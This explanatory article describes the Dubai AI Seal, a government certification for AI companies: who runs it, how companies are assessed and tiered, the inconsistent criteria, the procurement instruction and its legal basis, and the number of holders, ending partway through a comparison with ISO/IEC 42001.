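# The Dubai AI Seal: how Dubai certifies and ranks AI companies

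## Why Dubai created the AI Seal and who runs it

The Dubai AI Seal is a free certification that the government of Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), gives to companies that work with artificial intelligence (AI). Any company with a Dubai licence can apply if it offers AI products or services or builds AI into what it sells. The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DCAI), a government body, reviews the applications. Successful applicants receive a seal with a serial number and one of six tiers, from E (lowest) to S (highest), which they may display on their websites and in their advertising. Customers can check a seal by looking up its serial number online. DCAI calls the scheme a "verification system" on its page *Dubai AI Seal* (2025).

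The seal affects public spending as well as reputation. In October 2025 Dubai's Department of Finance (DOF) called on government entities to buy AI services and consultancy only from companies that hold the seal, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Finance calls on government entities to contract AI certified suppliers*. The scheme was still open a year later, when Nayeem (2026) explained how to apply in *Is your Dubai AI business certified?*, on the news site Emirates 24|7.

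### The chain of responsibility

The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DCAI) assesses applicants and awards the seal. The Dubai Future Foundation (DFF) oversees DCAI. DFF is a government foundation, set up in 2016, that works to speed up the adoption of new technology in the UAE. Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the Crown Prince of Dubai, chairs its board of trustees. DCAI launched the seal under his directives, according to the government announcement *Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence launches 'AI Seal'* (Dubai Protocol, 2025).

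Senior members of government are at the top of this chain. Sheikh Hamdan is also the UAE's deputy prime minister and minister of defence. When the ruler of Dubai restructured the foundation's board by decree in 2025, he kept Sheikh Hamdan as chairman and named Mohammad Al Gergawi vice chairman and managing director and Omar Al Olama deputy managing director, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues decree to restructure the Board of Trustees* (2025). Al Gergawi and Al Olama were both federal ministers when DCAI opened, and Al Olama was responsible for AI. Sheikh Hamdan was still chairman on 26 October 2026, when he visited that year's Dubai AI Festival, covered in Emarat Al Youm's *حمدان بن محمد يشهد انطلاق الدورة الثالثة من «مهرجان دبي للذكاء الاصطناعي»* (2026). Khalfan Belhoul is the foundation's chief executive, and Saeed Al Falasi is the executive director of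 DCAI.

Sheikh Hamdan launched DCAI in June 2023. The Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence* lists four bodies that the government initially assigned to oversee its work: the foundation, the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority, the Dubai Media Council and the Dubai Digital Authority. By April 2024 the government was describing DCAI as part of the foundation, and its later statements on the seal mention only the foundation as overseer.

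The seal is one programme of DCAI, which mainly works to get AI into use. Certifying companies was not among the tasks that the government announced for the centre in 2023. DCAI was to help government entities use AI, train 1,000 employees from more than 30 of them, start dozens of pilot projects and support more than 20 technology startups. It was also to develop legislation on AI, study the ethical and social effects of generative AI, and attract technology from abroad. Much of its work is still of this kind. In December 2025 the Dubai Media Office reported on the second round of a DCAI accelerator, in which companies and government teams had built tools such as call-centre assistants and a system for positioning ambulances. In October 2026 DCAI opened GenDubAI, a website that helps parents understand how their children use AI, as reported in TradeArabia's *Dubai launches first family AI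 literacy platform* (2026).

### From the Blueprint to the launch

The policy behind the seal is the Dubai Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence, a plan that the government reviews every year. Sheikh Hamdan launched it on 29 April 2024. Its targets are economic, and they come from a wider programme called the Dubai Economic Agenda D33: the digital economy is to add AED100 billion (about $27 billion) a year to Dubai's economy, and digital tools are to raise productivity by 50 per cent. Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches Dubai Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five measures for the first year:

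- a chief AI officer in every government entity, with DCAI assessing the candidates;
- an incubator for AI and Web3 companies (Web3 is a loose name for internet services built on blockchains);
- an AI week in schools and universities;
- land for data centres;
- a new commercial licence for AI businesses.

The Blueprint did not list a certification scheme. The seal is separate from the licence that permits a company to trade, and is open only to companies that already have one. But the Blueprint did commit Dubai to both attracting AI companies and using more AI inside government. A city that does both will soon have many companies trying to sell AI to many public buyers who are new to the technology. In June 2024 Sheikh Hamdan approved the first 22 chief AI officers.

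In December 2024, DCAI reported that more than 800 companies specialising in AI were operating in Dubai. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai is rapidly strengthening its position as a global AI hub*, 72 per cent of them were startups or small and medium enterprises, and 48 per cent worked mainly on developing AI software. If those shares apply to the whole count, that is roughly 575 and 385 companies.

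A third figure, 66 per cent, is harder to interpret. The media office first described it as the share of companies that had chosen Dubai as a global hub "to test, implement, and apply" AI, but later in the same announcement said that two-thirds of the companies had selected Dubai as their headquarters. The claims differ because a firm based in London or Bangalore can test a product in Dubai without moving its head office there.

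The government published little about how DCAI arrived at these numbers. Middle East AI News' *Dubai boasts 800 AI companies* (2024) calls the study a survey and gives the percentages as shares of the firms surveyed, which suggests that DCAI put questions to companies. There is no public record of how many replied or how DCAI decided that a company specialised in AI. The total is best treated as the government's estimate. It depends heavily on what counts as an "AI company", and deciding that for individual companies is a large part of what DCAI now does when it awards the seal.

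DCAI announced the seal a few weeks later, on 20 January 2025. Some later coverage, including The National's October 2025 news report *Dubai Finance Department urges government agencies to use companies with AI seals*, dates the start to April 2025, but that was when Sheikh Hamdan met the first holders at Dubai AI Week.

### The problem of telling AI suppliers apart

AI buyers usually see little of a product beyond its advertising and output. An answer in a chat window may come from a large language model, a ten-year-old script or a person typing in another country, and all three can look alike in a sales demonstration. They differ considerably in what they cost to run, how they fail and who can see the customer's data. An engineer with access to the system could tell them apart in an afternoon, but a procurement officer seldom has an engineer or that access.

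Sellers have a reason to exploit this. AI washing means marketing a product or company as using AI when it uses little or none. The term copies "greenwashing", and lawyers often use it more broadly. Protzmann's *AI Washing and the Law* defines it as exaggerating or misrepresenting what a product's AI can do. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told The National that sellers often rebrand basic algorithms and automation as something more sophisticated. He approved of Dubai's attempt to bring order to a "noisy AI market" but warned against certification as a "box-ticking exercise". DCAI's website, as quoted by The National, promises buyers "protection from irrelevant suppliers and AI washing".

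The National illustrated the danger with an American shopping app called nate. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced that a grand jury had indicted the app's founder, Albert Saniger, on one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). The app supposedly let users buy from any online shop with a single tap, while AI chose the size, filled in the billing details and confirmed the order. Prosecutors allege that the app's actual automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines completed the orders by hand. They also allege that Saniger told investors the app worked without human intervention except in unusual cases, and raised more than $40 million partly through such statements. Saniger pleaded not guilty in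 December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims* (2025).

The alleged victims here were investors, whereas the Dubai scheme is for customers. The case is still relevant to any scheme of this kind because, according to prosecutors, nate did have some AI. Saniger had acquired the technology from another firm and hired a team of data scientists to develop it, but it never became able to complete purchases consistently. Nate could truthfully have said that it employed AI specialists and was working on an AI product. The damaging fact was the automation rate, and prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it and told employees to keep it secret. Nate could therefore have passed a check on the company but failed a check on the product.

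### What a certificate covers and who does the checking

In certification, an assessing body declares that a company, product or process meets stated criteria. The conclusions a buyer can draw from a certificate depend on whether the body assessed the company, the product or the process.

An assessor certifies a product by testing the product itself against a specification. For an app like nate, this might mean running a few hundred purchases and counting how many went through without human help. The result applies only to the version tested, which is a limitation with AI because developers often release updates that can change how a system behaves.

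Certifying a management system means examining how an organisation runs its processes, such as who is responsible for what, how staff identify and record risks, and what happens after something goes wrong. The international standard for managing AI in this way is ISO/IEC 42001:2023. An organisation does not need to sell AI to meet it. The AI department of Dubai Police obtained a certificate in 2025, according to *Dubai Police awarded ISO certification for Artificial Intelligence Management System* (2025), from the government's Dubai Media Office. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a financial district, followed in November 2026, according to TradeArabia's *DIFC first to get ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for AI governance* (2026). Neither certificate shows that a particular AI system gives accurate results.

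A company certificate concerns the business as a whole, for example its activities, staff and past projects. The Dubai AI Seal is a certificate of this kind. DCAI gives each successful applicant one tier and one serial number, however many products the company sells. A buyer who checks the number learns that DCAI has recognised the business as an AI supplier.

People who work with standards distinguish three kinds of assessment by who does the checking. In a first-party assessment, the company assesses itself, and its marketing claims are the most informal version of this. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a stake as a user, typically a customer inspecting a supplier before signing a contract. The investors who questioned Saniger before putting money into nate were in a similar position, and the prosecutors' account shows how such a check can fail when the person being examined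 supplies the answers. A third-party assessment comes from a body independent of both seller and buyer, such as Bureau Veritas, the commercial certification company that issued Dubai Police's certificate. DCAI, which assesses companies for the seal, is separate from those companies but belongs to the same government as the public entities that buy from them.

Descriptions of the seal do not always call it a certification. *United Arab Emirates*, a client note from the law firm Baker McKenzie, calls it an "accreditation". Standards bodies normally use that word for formal recognition that a certifier is competent to issue certificates. The seal is a certification because DCAI gives it to suppliers rather than to certifiers.

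### Two stated aims

Official statements usually say that the seal is meant both to help Dubai's AI industry grow and to show buyers which suppliers they can trust. The main statements are the launch announcement, DCAI's page, and two Dubai Media Office publications. These are *Hamdan bin Mohammed meets with first batch of companies* (2025), from the April meeting, and *'Dubai AI Seal' Sets Industry Standard for Trusted AI*, which quotes Al Falasi.

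| Statement | Growing the industry | Identifying suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Launch announcement, January 2025 (Dubai Protocol) | Create business opportunities for AI companies in Dubai and recognise their importance to its economy | Offer a reliable way to verify AI providers, and a network of companies for "secure and responsible AI solutions" |
| April 2025 meeting (Dubai Media Office) | Create business opportunities and recognise the sector's potential for jobs | Help organisations find companies with high standards of "quality, security, and responsible use" |
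| Al Falasi, 2025 (Dubai Media Office) | Attract leading technology companies and startups | Build "a trusted ecosystem of AI pioneers" |
| DCAI's web page, 2025 (Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence) | Speed up the growth of Dubai's AI industry | Give the seal only to businesses that "genuinely provide AI technology" |

The right-hand column contains two different promises. DCAI's page promises authenticity, meaning that a holder really does supply AI. The January and April announcements also present holders as secure and responsible. A company could meet the first description but not the second if, for example, it sold a real face-recognition system but left the database open to intruders.

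The seal also reflects both aims. According to DCAI, the award marks a company as a genuine AI business, while the tier shows how much that company contributes to Dubai's economy. DCAI has been responsible for attracting AI technology to Dubai since 2023, and since 2025 it has also decided which companies may carry the seal.

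## How companies are assessed and placed in six tiers

The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DCAI) assesses companies in three steps. A company fills in an online form, DCAI's team classifies the business, and a successful applicant receives the seal. DCAI describes each step in one sentence on its seal page. Lawyers, journalists and seal holders have added some detail, but nobody has publicly explained how DCAI decides which tier a company belongs in.

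### Who can apply

Dubai-licensed companies of any size can apply, but official descriptions of who qualifies differ. At the launch in January 2025, the government invited technology companies that provide AI-related products or services. By May, the Dubai Media Office also included companies that "incorporate AI into their offerings". Under that wording, a chain of clinics that uses AI to read scans could apply.

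A company's head office can be abroad. Baker McKenzie noticed that the application form lets a company give a headquarters outside Dubai, and X0PA AI (2026), a recruitment-software company based in Singapore, announced that its UAE business had received the seal. But DCAI, as quoted by The National, reserves the seal for companies with "proven and verified activities in Dubai", so a licence and an empty office should not be enough. DCAI does not say how much activity it expects.

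Applying was still free in October 2026, according to Nayeem. This helps small companies and removes a common conflict of interest. Commercial certifiers usually charge the companies they assess, so they have a financial reason to keep them happy. DCAI does not have that reason, although it has a mandate to grow Dubai's AI industry.

### What applicants tell DCAI

The form asks what a company does with AI, including machine learning (software that learns patterns from data). According to Baker McKenzie, applicants must say, among other things, whether they:

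- develop AI libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, and make them available to software developers;
- develop software that contains AI and sell it as an AI product;
- use AI in a product or service that they do not sell as an AI product.

A company that publishes speech-recognition code for programmers would answer yes to the first question, the maker of a transcription app to the second, and a courier that plans its routes with machine learning to the third. Some companies could answer yes to all three. The answers show how close a business is to the technology, but not how well its AI works. They are useful against AI washing because the courier would have to lie to pass as an AI developer.

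At least some applicants also supply evidence. Omnix (2026), a technology company that obtained the seal in March 2026, reported giving DCAI project information, client references, details of its technical architecture and documented business outcomes. An engineer could use the architecture details to tell a machine-learning system from an ordinary script, and DCAI could ask the clients to confirm the applicant's claims. Omnix did not say whether DCAI called the clients or watched a system run, and its press release describes only one application, so the process may differ for others. For a company like nate, the documented outcomes would be the most important evidence, but only if somebody had checked the figures independently.

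### How DCAI classifies a business

DCAI's team assesses each application using the Dubai AI Business Activity Classification System. DCAI's seal page names the system but does not give its rules. The National, drawing on DCAI's description, lists five qualifying activities: AI consulting, development, infrastructure, integration and ancillary services. These are probably the system's main headings, though the article does not connect the two.

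On an ordinary reading, consultants advise clients about AI, developers build models or software, infrastructure companies supply computing power, and integrators fit existing AI products into clients' systems. "Ancillary services" is much vaguer. It could cover labelling data, training staff or recruiting engineers, so the scheme's scope depends on which services DCAI counts as ancillary.

The five categories do not fully match the form's questions. A data-centre operator that rents out computing power but writes no AI software would answer no to all three questions that Baker McKenzie reports, yet infrastructure qualifies. The courier can answer yes to a question on the form but does not obviously belong in any of the five categories. The government's May 2025 invitation to apply covers the courier, but DCAI's seal page limits the award to genuine providers of AI technology, so a company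 in this position will have to apply to find out whether it qualifies.

### The serial number

Buyers can check a seal's serial number online to catch a seller that has copied the logo from a competitor. They should also check that the number belongs to the company signing the contract, since a group can have many subsidiaries. X0PA AI, for example, names its UAE company as the recipient.

DCAI does not mention the award date or the approved activities when it describes the check. It also gives no standard processing time, but the earliest holders had their seals within about three months of the launch.

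### The official criteria do not match

The government first listed the criteria in its launch announcement, Dubai Protocol's *Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence launches 'AI Seal' to certify trusted AI* (2025). It gave another version three months later in the Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed meets with first batch of companies granted Dubai AI* (2025). In October 2025, the finance department (DOF) repeated the original list in a Dubai Media Office announcement. Two Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence web pages give further versions.

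| Date and source | Criteria |
|---|---|
| January 2025, launch announcement (Dubai Protocol) | "Six key areas": activities and services; number of employees specialising in AI; current and future projects; public and private partnerships |
| April 2025, meeting with first holders (Dubai Media Office) | AI activities and services; number of specialised AI engineers; current and upcoming projects; government and private partnerships |
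| October 2025, DOF announcement (Dubai Media Office) | The January list, again with "six key areas" |
| December 2025, overview page (Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence) | Nature and scope of AI services; number of specialised AI professionals; government and private partnerships; maturity and impact of existing AI projects; data security, transparency and accountability standards |
| January 2026, seal page (Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence) | For the tiers: activities and services; current and future projects; economic contribution to the AI sector |

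The announcements name only four areas, so the phrase "six key areas" looks like a mistake. The government may have reached six by counting current and future projects separately, and public and private partnerships separately, but neither announcement explains the number.

Some of the differences in wording could change a company's result. A company with ten AI specialists, of whom three are engineers and the rest sell, train or advise, would do better under the January wording than under the April one. Counting future projects helps a young company that has signed its first contracts but delivered little, but the December list mentions only existing projects.

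The largest difference is the criterion on data security, transparency and accountability, which appears only in the December list. It is the only criterion in the table that deals with how a company controls risk. The criteria that the government gave in January and April included nothing to test its claims that holders were secure and responsible. DCAI may have added the criterion later, or the press releases may have left it out. It is also unclear whether "standards" means a written policy, a certificate from another body or proof that the controls work, and a buyer would learn much more from some of these than from others.

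*325 companies apply for Dubai AI Seal* (2025), from the trade newsletter Middle East AI News, gives another list of criteria: AI workforce, product maturity, partnerships, and research and development based in the UAE. No official list includes research and development. Maturity later appeared on DCAI's page, so the newsletter may have had a fuller list than the one in the press releases, but it does not name its source.

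### What the tiers mean

The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DCAI) has been more consistent about the tiers, which it ties to a company's economic contribution. It already defined them this way on a December 2024 version of its seal page, before the public launch. The sentence in the last row of the table was added later and also refers to economic contribution.

The tiers are therefore not safety grades. A company's tier does not show whether DCAI found its product risky or put it through a harder test. DCAI does not define the tiers between S and E, so a buyer cannot know what a Tier B company has done that a Tier C company has not. The economic measure is also loose, because DCAI refers in one place to Dubai's economy and in others to its AI economy or AI sector. A port operator that moves more containers with AI adds to Dubai's economy, but a small company that makes tools for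 other AI developers may matter more to the AI sector.

Holders often describe their tiers in terms other than DCAI's. X0PA AI, which received Tier E, told customers that companies with the seal had demonstrated "advanced AI security protocols" and transparent algorithmic decisions. e& enterprise (2025), the digital arm of the telecoms group e&, described its Tier S as a sign of "exceptional governance" and operational excellence as well as economic impact. The two companies are at opposite ends of the scale but make similar claims about governance, which suggests that governance does not separate the tiers. Their statements are marketing, and DCAI's definition should take precedence. Consultants' guides can also be unreliable. NH Management's *The Dubai AI Seal A Strategic Guide for Businesses* describes three risk-based tiers and names the Dubai Digital Authority as the certifier, but neither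 detail matches DCAI's own pages.

### What DCAI has not published

On its overview page DCAI describes the criteria as "clear, transparent". The headings are public, but the rules for applying them are not. Neither DCAI's pages on the seal nor the government's announcements give:

- the weight of each criterion;
- the score or size that a company needs for each tier;
- any test that a product must pass;
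- any audit of the company, before or after the award;
- how long a seal is valid, or how a holder renews it;
- the grounds on which DCAI can withdraw a seal;
- a way to appeal against a refusal or a low tier.

Some of these rules may exist in the terms applicants accept or in DCAI's internal procedures, but buyers cannot rely on rules they have not seen.

DCAI can reasonably keep exact weights and thresholds private. If companies knew, for example, that Tier B required 20 AI specialists, some would change a few job titles to qualify. The reason for keeping a validity period or an appeals procedure private is less clear. A company that received the seal in April 2025 could since have lost its whole AI team, and a buyer who looks up the number cannot find a published rule on when DCAI would check again. An applicant that believes DCAI miscounted its staff does not know whom to ask for a correction.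 Mohammed Soliman, the analyst who warned about box-ticking, also told The National that consistency would be key. Outsiders cannot judge consistency without knowing the rules, or at least seeing the reasons for individual decisions.

### A worked example

The table uses DCAI's December 2025 criteria to compare two invented companies that sell software for finding fractures on X-rays. One is small and tests its product carefully, while the other is large, has many AI staff and contracts, and tests very little.

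| Criterion | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Nature and scope of AI services | One product | X-ray software, chatbots and consulting |
| Specialised AI professionals | 4 of 12 staff | 150 of 600 staff |
| Partnerships | One private clinic | Nine government entities and several banks |
| Maturity and impact of projects | One system, in daily use for a year | 40 systems in use |
| Data security, transparency and accountability | Tests every release on 5,000 scans and gives clients the error rates | Has a written policy but seldom tests before release |

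The large company has the advantage on most rows. It leads even on staff, because the criterion is the number of AI specialists and not their share of the workforce, which is a third at the small company and a quarter at the large one. The small company's strength is its testing, which could count only in the last row. It may not count even there, since a company can keep data secure and be open about its methods while its software misses fractures.

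Suppose an outsider tries to work out the tiers by marking each company out of ten on each of the five criteria. The small company gets 4, 1, 1, 6 and 10, and the large one gets 8, 10, 10, 7 and 3. If all the criteria count equally, the small company averages 4.4 and the large one 7.6. If the last criterion carries 60 per cent of the weight and the others 10 per cent each, the ranking reverses, with the small company at 7.2 and the large one at 5.3.

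DCAI's definition of the tiers makes the first result much more likely, because staff, contracts and projects are closer to economic contribution than test results are. But the outsider still cannot name a tier, because DCAI has not published the thresholds, and an average of 7.6 could mean B, A or S. The marks are also guesses, since DCAI has not published how many points 150 specialists are worth, or whether it uses points at all.

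A hospital choosing between the two products would probably see a higher tier on the large company's seal. It would have to ask both companies for their error rates to find out which product misses fewer fractures, and only the small company could provide them.

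## Government contracts and the number of certified companies

Before comparing error rates, a hospital run by the government of Dubai would have to find out whether it may buy from a company that lacks the seal. Official statements on this have differed since January 2025.

### How the requirement changed

| Date | Source | Work covered | Position of the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Dubai Protocol | UAE and Dubai government projects | Partners "must be AI Seal certified" |
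| April 2025 | Dubai Media Office | Government AI projects in Dubai | Companies must obtain it first |
| May 2025 | Dubai Media Office | "Upcoming" government-led AI initiatives and projects | It "will be a prerequisite" |
| October 2025 | Dubai Media Office | AI services and consultancy for Dubai government entities | DOF "urged" entities to contract only with holders |
| Undated overview page | Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence | Public sector collaborations and future tenders | Holders get "priority access" |

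The January version was the broadest. Read literally, it required companies to have an AI certificate for every government project, even road resurfacing. It also covered projects of the UAE's federal government, which Dubai does not run. By April the government had limited the condition to AI projects in Dubai, and in May it put the condition in the future tense. DCAI promises "priority access" on its overview page, which is hard to reconcile with the October wording because certificate holders would have no one to take priority over if government entities contracted only with them.

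Press coverage closely followed these shifts in the government's wording. In January, Gulf News, a Dubai newspaper, published Gokulan's *'AI Seal' now mandatory for UAE, Dubai government partnerships*. Four months later, Varghese's *UAE goes AI* (2025), in the same newspaper, described the seal as voluntary and "not currently mandatory", though likely to become a prerequisite for government-led AI projects. No official statement announced that Dubai had dropped a requirement between the two articles.

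Companies that hold the seal have also been cautious about calling it a requirement. In August 2025, Yango Group (2025), a technology company that runs delivery robots in the UAE, expected the seal to become "a reference point" when the government selects projects. In January 2026, a year after the government first said "must", X0PA AI wrote that the seal was "increasingly becoming a requirement" for partnerships with Dubai government entities. Most likely, the January 2025 condition was a statement of intent, which individual entities applied or ignored until the department in charge of public spending adopted it.

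### The instruction of October 2025

Dubai's Department of Finance (DOF), which supervises the government's finances, announced on 19 October 2025 that it had urged government entities to award contracts for AI services and consultancy only to companies with the seal.

The announcement uses both soft and hard language about whether entities must use certified suppliers. DOF's director general, Abdulrahman Saleh Al Saleh, spoke of "urging" entities to use them and, in his next sentence, of "requiring" the certificate. Elsewhere the announcement calls the measure an instruction, a directive and a procedure. The firmest duty it places on entities is only to inform AI consultants and service providers of "the requirement to obtain" the seal. A supplier that receives such a notice will reasonably think the seal is compulsory, although DOF has merely urged the entity that sent it to use certified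 suppliers. The National reported that DOF had "reminded" agencies to use the seals, as if the rule already existed.

In practice, the difference between urging and requiring may be small. DOF said the instruction followed directives from Sheikh Hamdan, the Crown Prince. A procurement officer who signed with an uncertified company would go against both DOF and the Crown Prince, which few would want to do. The difference matters more when something goes wrong, such as when a losing bidder complains that the winner had no seal.

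The scope is also loosely defined. Building a chatbot is clearly an AI service and advising on AI strategy is consultancy, but it is less clear what an entity should do when it buys a payroll package with one AI feature, or servers on which its own staff will run models. DOF did not address subcontractors either, so a certified company could perhaps win a contract and pass the technical work to an uncertified one.

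DCAI considers government partnerships when it assesses applicants, and companies are now supposed to have the seal before they get government contracts. Companies that already have public clients therefore have an advantage in getting the seal, which in turn helps them win more public clients. Newcomers can still qualify if DCAI gives enough credit for private clients and planned projects, but it has not published how it weights the criteria.

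### Whether the law supports it

DOF said its instruction was in line with Article 15 of the law on government contracts. The official English translation of the Government of Dubai's *Law No. (12) of 2020* (2020) lists seven procurement rules under that article, none of which mentions the seal or any similar certificate. The relevant rule, the first, requires a company that does business in the UAE to be licensed and registered there, and authorised to provide what the government entity is buying.

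Article 15 is therefore a basis for requiring a UAE licence, but not for requiring the seal. The seal is a voluntary certificate for companies that already have a licence to trade, and DCAI has never described it as a permit, so any argument by DOF that a company without the seal is not "authorised" to supply AI would be weak. DOF's summary of the article is also stricter than the article itself, because it limits government contracts to companies licensed and registered in the UAE. The article's licence rule covers only companies that do business in the country, and Article 16 allows government entities to contract with foreign companies operating outside it, subject to the law's other conditions.

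Other articles provide a better basis for requiring the seal. Article 16 requires bidders to meet any conditions the government entity sets, so a hospital could require the seal in its tender. If it did, Article 37 would require the hospital's tender committee to disqualify any bidder without the seal and give reasons. However, Article 15 lets the committee accept a non-conforming bid when the public interest calls for it, again with reasons.

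If the hospital left the seal out of its tender, Article 5 would be the relevant provision. It requires government entities to follow the procurement policies that DOF adopts, and makes a contract that breaches them "voidable where the public interest so requires". A voidable contract remains valid until someone with the power to cancel it does so. It is uncertain whether the October instruction counts as such a policy. The word "directive" suggests that it does, but it is hard to see how an entity could breach a policy that only urges action.

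The law also gives a reason not to restrict contracts to seal holders. Article 14 requires entities to invite as many specialised companies as possible and to give all bidders fair and equal opportunities, which is harder if few companies hold the seal. An entity could reply that the same article requires it to verify each supplier's technical capabilities, and that the seal provides part of that verification.

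### Who can still bid

Suppose the hospital invites bids for software that reads scans, and four companies are interested. The table compares their position under the 2020 law with their position if the hospital follows DOF's instruction exactly.

| Bidder | Under the law alone | Under DOF's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dubai company with a Tier E seal | Can bid | Can bid |
| Dubai company without a seal | Can bid | Must obtain the seal, which is free |
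| Company licensed only in Abu Dhabi | Can bid | Cannot apply for the seal without a Dubai licence |
| Foreign company operating outside the UAE | Can bid, subject to extra conditions | Cannot apply for the seal without a Dubai licence |

The first row follows from DOF not setting a minimum tier. Under the published wording, a company in the lowest tier is as eligible for government contracts as one in the highest. An individual government entity could require a higher tier, since Article 16 lets it add conditions.

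The last two rows show the largest practical effect. Even if the law would allow a company in Abu Dhabi or Bangalore to compete, it has to set up a licensed business in Dubai first or sell through a company that has the seal. This suits Dubai's aim of attracting AI companies, but the hospital could miss out on the best product on the market if the maker has no interest in opening an office there. DOF announced no exemption for such cases.

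Article 4 of the 2020 law excludes entities whose own legislation sets special purchasing rules, public-private partnerships under two separate laws, and anything that the chairman of Dubai's Executive Council exempts. Public bodies outside the law could still do as DOF asks, but the penalty in Article 5 would not apply to them.

Federal ministries buy under a separate federal law of 2023, whose detailed rules are in the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Cabinet Resolution No. (122) of 2024* (2024), while DOF is a department of Dubai. The January 2025 announcement nevertheless included "UAE" projects. Baker McKenzie's lawyers thought it was not yet clear whether federal bodies or other emirates would recognise the seal, and the later official statements do not settle the question.

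There is little evidence that the instruction is enforced. DOF gave no start date, set no penalty for entities that ignore it, and did not say what should happen to existing contracts at renewal. A general web search finds no 2026 tender that requires the seal. This is weak evidence that none exists, because entities announce tenders through the government's own electronic system and give the full conditions to companies that pay for the documents. In October 2026, a year after the instruction, Nayeem's guide still promoted the seal as something that "unlocks government contracts".

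### From 325 applications to an unknown number of seals

The most quoted figure about the scheme, 325, is the number of companies that applied for the seal, but some outlets misreported it. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, gave the number at Dubai AI Week in April 2025. Unlock Blockchain, a news site, reported that 325 companies had been awarded the seal. Middle East AI News had also written "awarded", but corrected its article on 22 April after the event's organisers explained that more than 325 companies had applied and had not necessarily received anything. The Dubai Media Office confirmed in May that the 325 were applicants.

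Varghese dated the count to 15 May, more than three weeks after the correction. Either applications had almost stopped or, as seems more likely, officials were repeating the April number. The 325 figure therefore probably dates from the scheme's first three months.

The media office added that the applicants represented "77 international offices". This could mean that 77 applicants, about 24 per cent of the total, were local offices of foreign companies. It could also mean that the applicants had 77 offices abroad between them, which would be much weaker evidence of foreign interest.

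The government named nine of the first recipients. The telecoms group e& and the American computer company IBM received Tier S. The government did not give the tiers of the other seven: Beinex Consulting, CSP Solutions, iO Health, CAMB.AI, Prop-AI, Rounak and InnovaSense. CAMB.AI makes translation and voice software, but Rounak's managing director explained the company's application as "a natural next step as we look to adopt AI". The remark is odd because DCAI reserves the seal for genuine AI providers, and it suggests that DCAI interpreted the category generously in the first round.

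Most of the names of companies certified later come from the companies themselves. Yango Group announced a Tier S seal on 26 August 2025, and X0PA AI announced a Tier E seal in January 2026. Remitex, which makes regulatory compliance software, also has Tier E, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *Remitex (RETL / DIGI) Awarded Prestigious Dubai AI Seal*. Omnix had received its seal by March 2026, but the trade site Consultancy-me.com did not give its tier in *Omnix International recognized as Dubai AI Seal enterprise* (2026).

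Together these make 13 named holders, but the total could be higher because the media office presented its nine as examples and companies don't have to announce their seals. The 13 also don't reliably show how holders are distributed across the tiers. Only five have public tiers, three in S and two in E, and companies may see little benefit in advertising a middle tier such as C.

No official total of Seal holders was found in English or Arabic. On DCAI's overview page, the section on the scheme's impact so far describes the Crown Prince's meeting with the first recipients but gives no number.

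### Why 41 per cent is a misleading figure

Middle East AI News compared the 325 applications with the roughly 800 AI companies that the government had counted in Dubai, and called the result "a good start". The applications equal about 41 per cent of the companies counted, but that is not the share that the government has certified. To calculate a certification rate, one would need to divide the number of seals awarded by the number of applications that DCAI had decided, and neither figure is public.

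The percentage is also an imprecise measure of uptake, because the two numbers cover different kinds of company. The Dubai Media Office's 800 were companies specialising in AI, but the seal is also open to companies that build AI into what they offer, such as a property agency. The actual split among the 325 applicants is unknown, but if 100 were businesses of that sort, only 225 AI specialists would have applied, or 28 per cent of the 800.

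Both numbers are also old. The figure of 800 dates from December 2024. During 2025 an official business body supported 1,690 digital startups in setting up or expanding, and about 15 per cent of them, or roughly 250, specialised in AI, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy supported the establishment and expansion*. Some of these may already have been included in the 800, but the total has probably grown. The number of applications has probably grown too, because six months after the minister's count DOF gave suppliers a strong reason to apply.

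### Soliman's warning

Mohammed Soliman, the Middle East Institute analyst, was mostly favourable about the seal when he spoke to The National just after DOF's instruction. He saw reason for optimism in how Dubai was using the seals so far, and advised other cities and countries to take notice. He thinks Dubai wants to be known for defining responsible AI as well as adopting it. His warning about box-ticking concerned what would come next: "The idea is right but the follow through matters."

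The article included no reply from DCAI or DOF, and neither seems to have answered him elsewhere. Al Olama had set a demanding standard six months earlier, when he said that the government wanted to know who was building the best AI in the UAE and who was "simply repackaging open-source models", according to Unlock Blockchain. A certifier that applied this standard would reject some applicants or place them in a low tier. DCAI could show that it does this by publishing how many companies it has refused and how many are in each tier, without revealing its scoring rules or naming any company.

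## How the seal compares with other AI certification schemes

Several other schemes assess AI companies or their products, and most publish more of their rules than DCAI does. This section compares the seal with four of them: the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, Singapore's AI Verify, the European Union's AI Act, and Regulation 10 of the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC). It looks at how each would treat a company that sells software for ranking job applicants.

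### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard from December 2023 that Dubai Police's AI department met in 2025. It covers how an organisation develops, deploys and oversees AI, including transparency, bias, human oversight and risk, according to Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026). Anyone can buy the text, so applicants know the requirements in advance.

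An auditor at the recruitment-software company would ask for its AI policies, its risk and impact assessments, and its statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company uses and explains why it leaves out others. *DIFC Regulation 10* (Malik, 2026), a guide from the compliance-software company Vanta, lists these as the core documents. The auditor would then interview staff and check records to see whether staff follow the policies. The software could still rank people badly, because a company can meet the standard with a mediocre product if it measures and records the errors and makes someone responsible for deciding whether they are acceptable.

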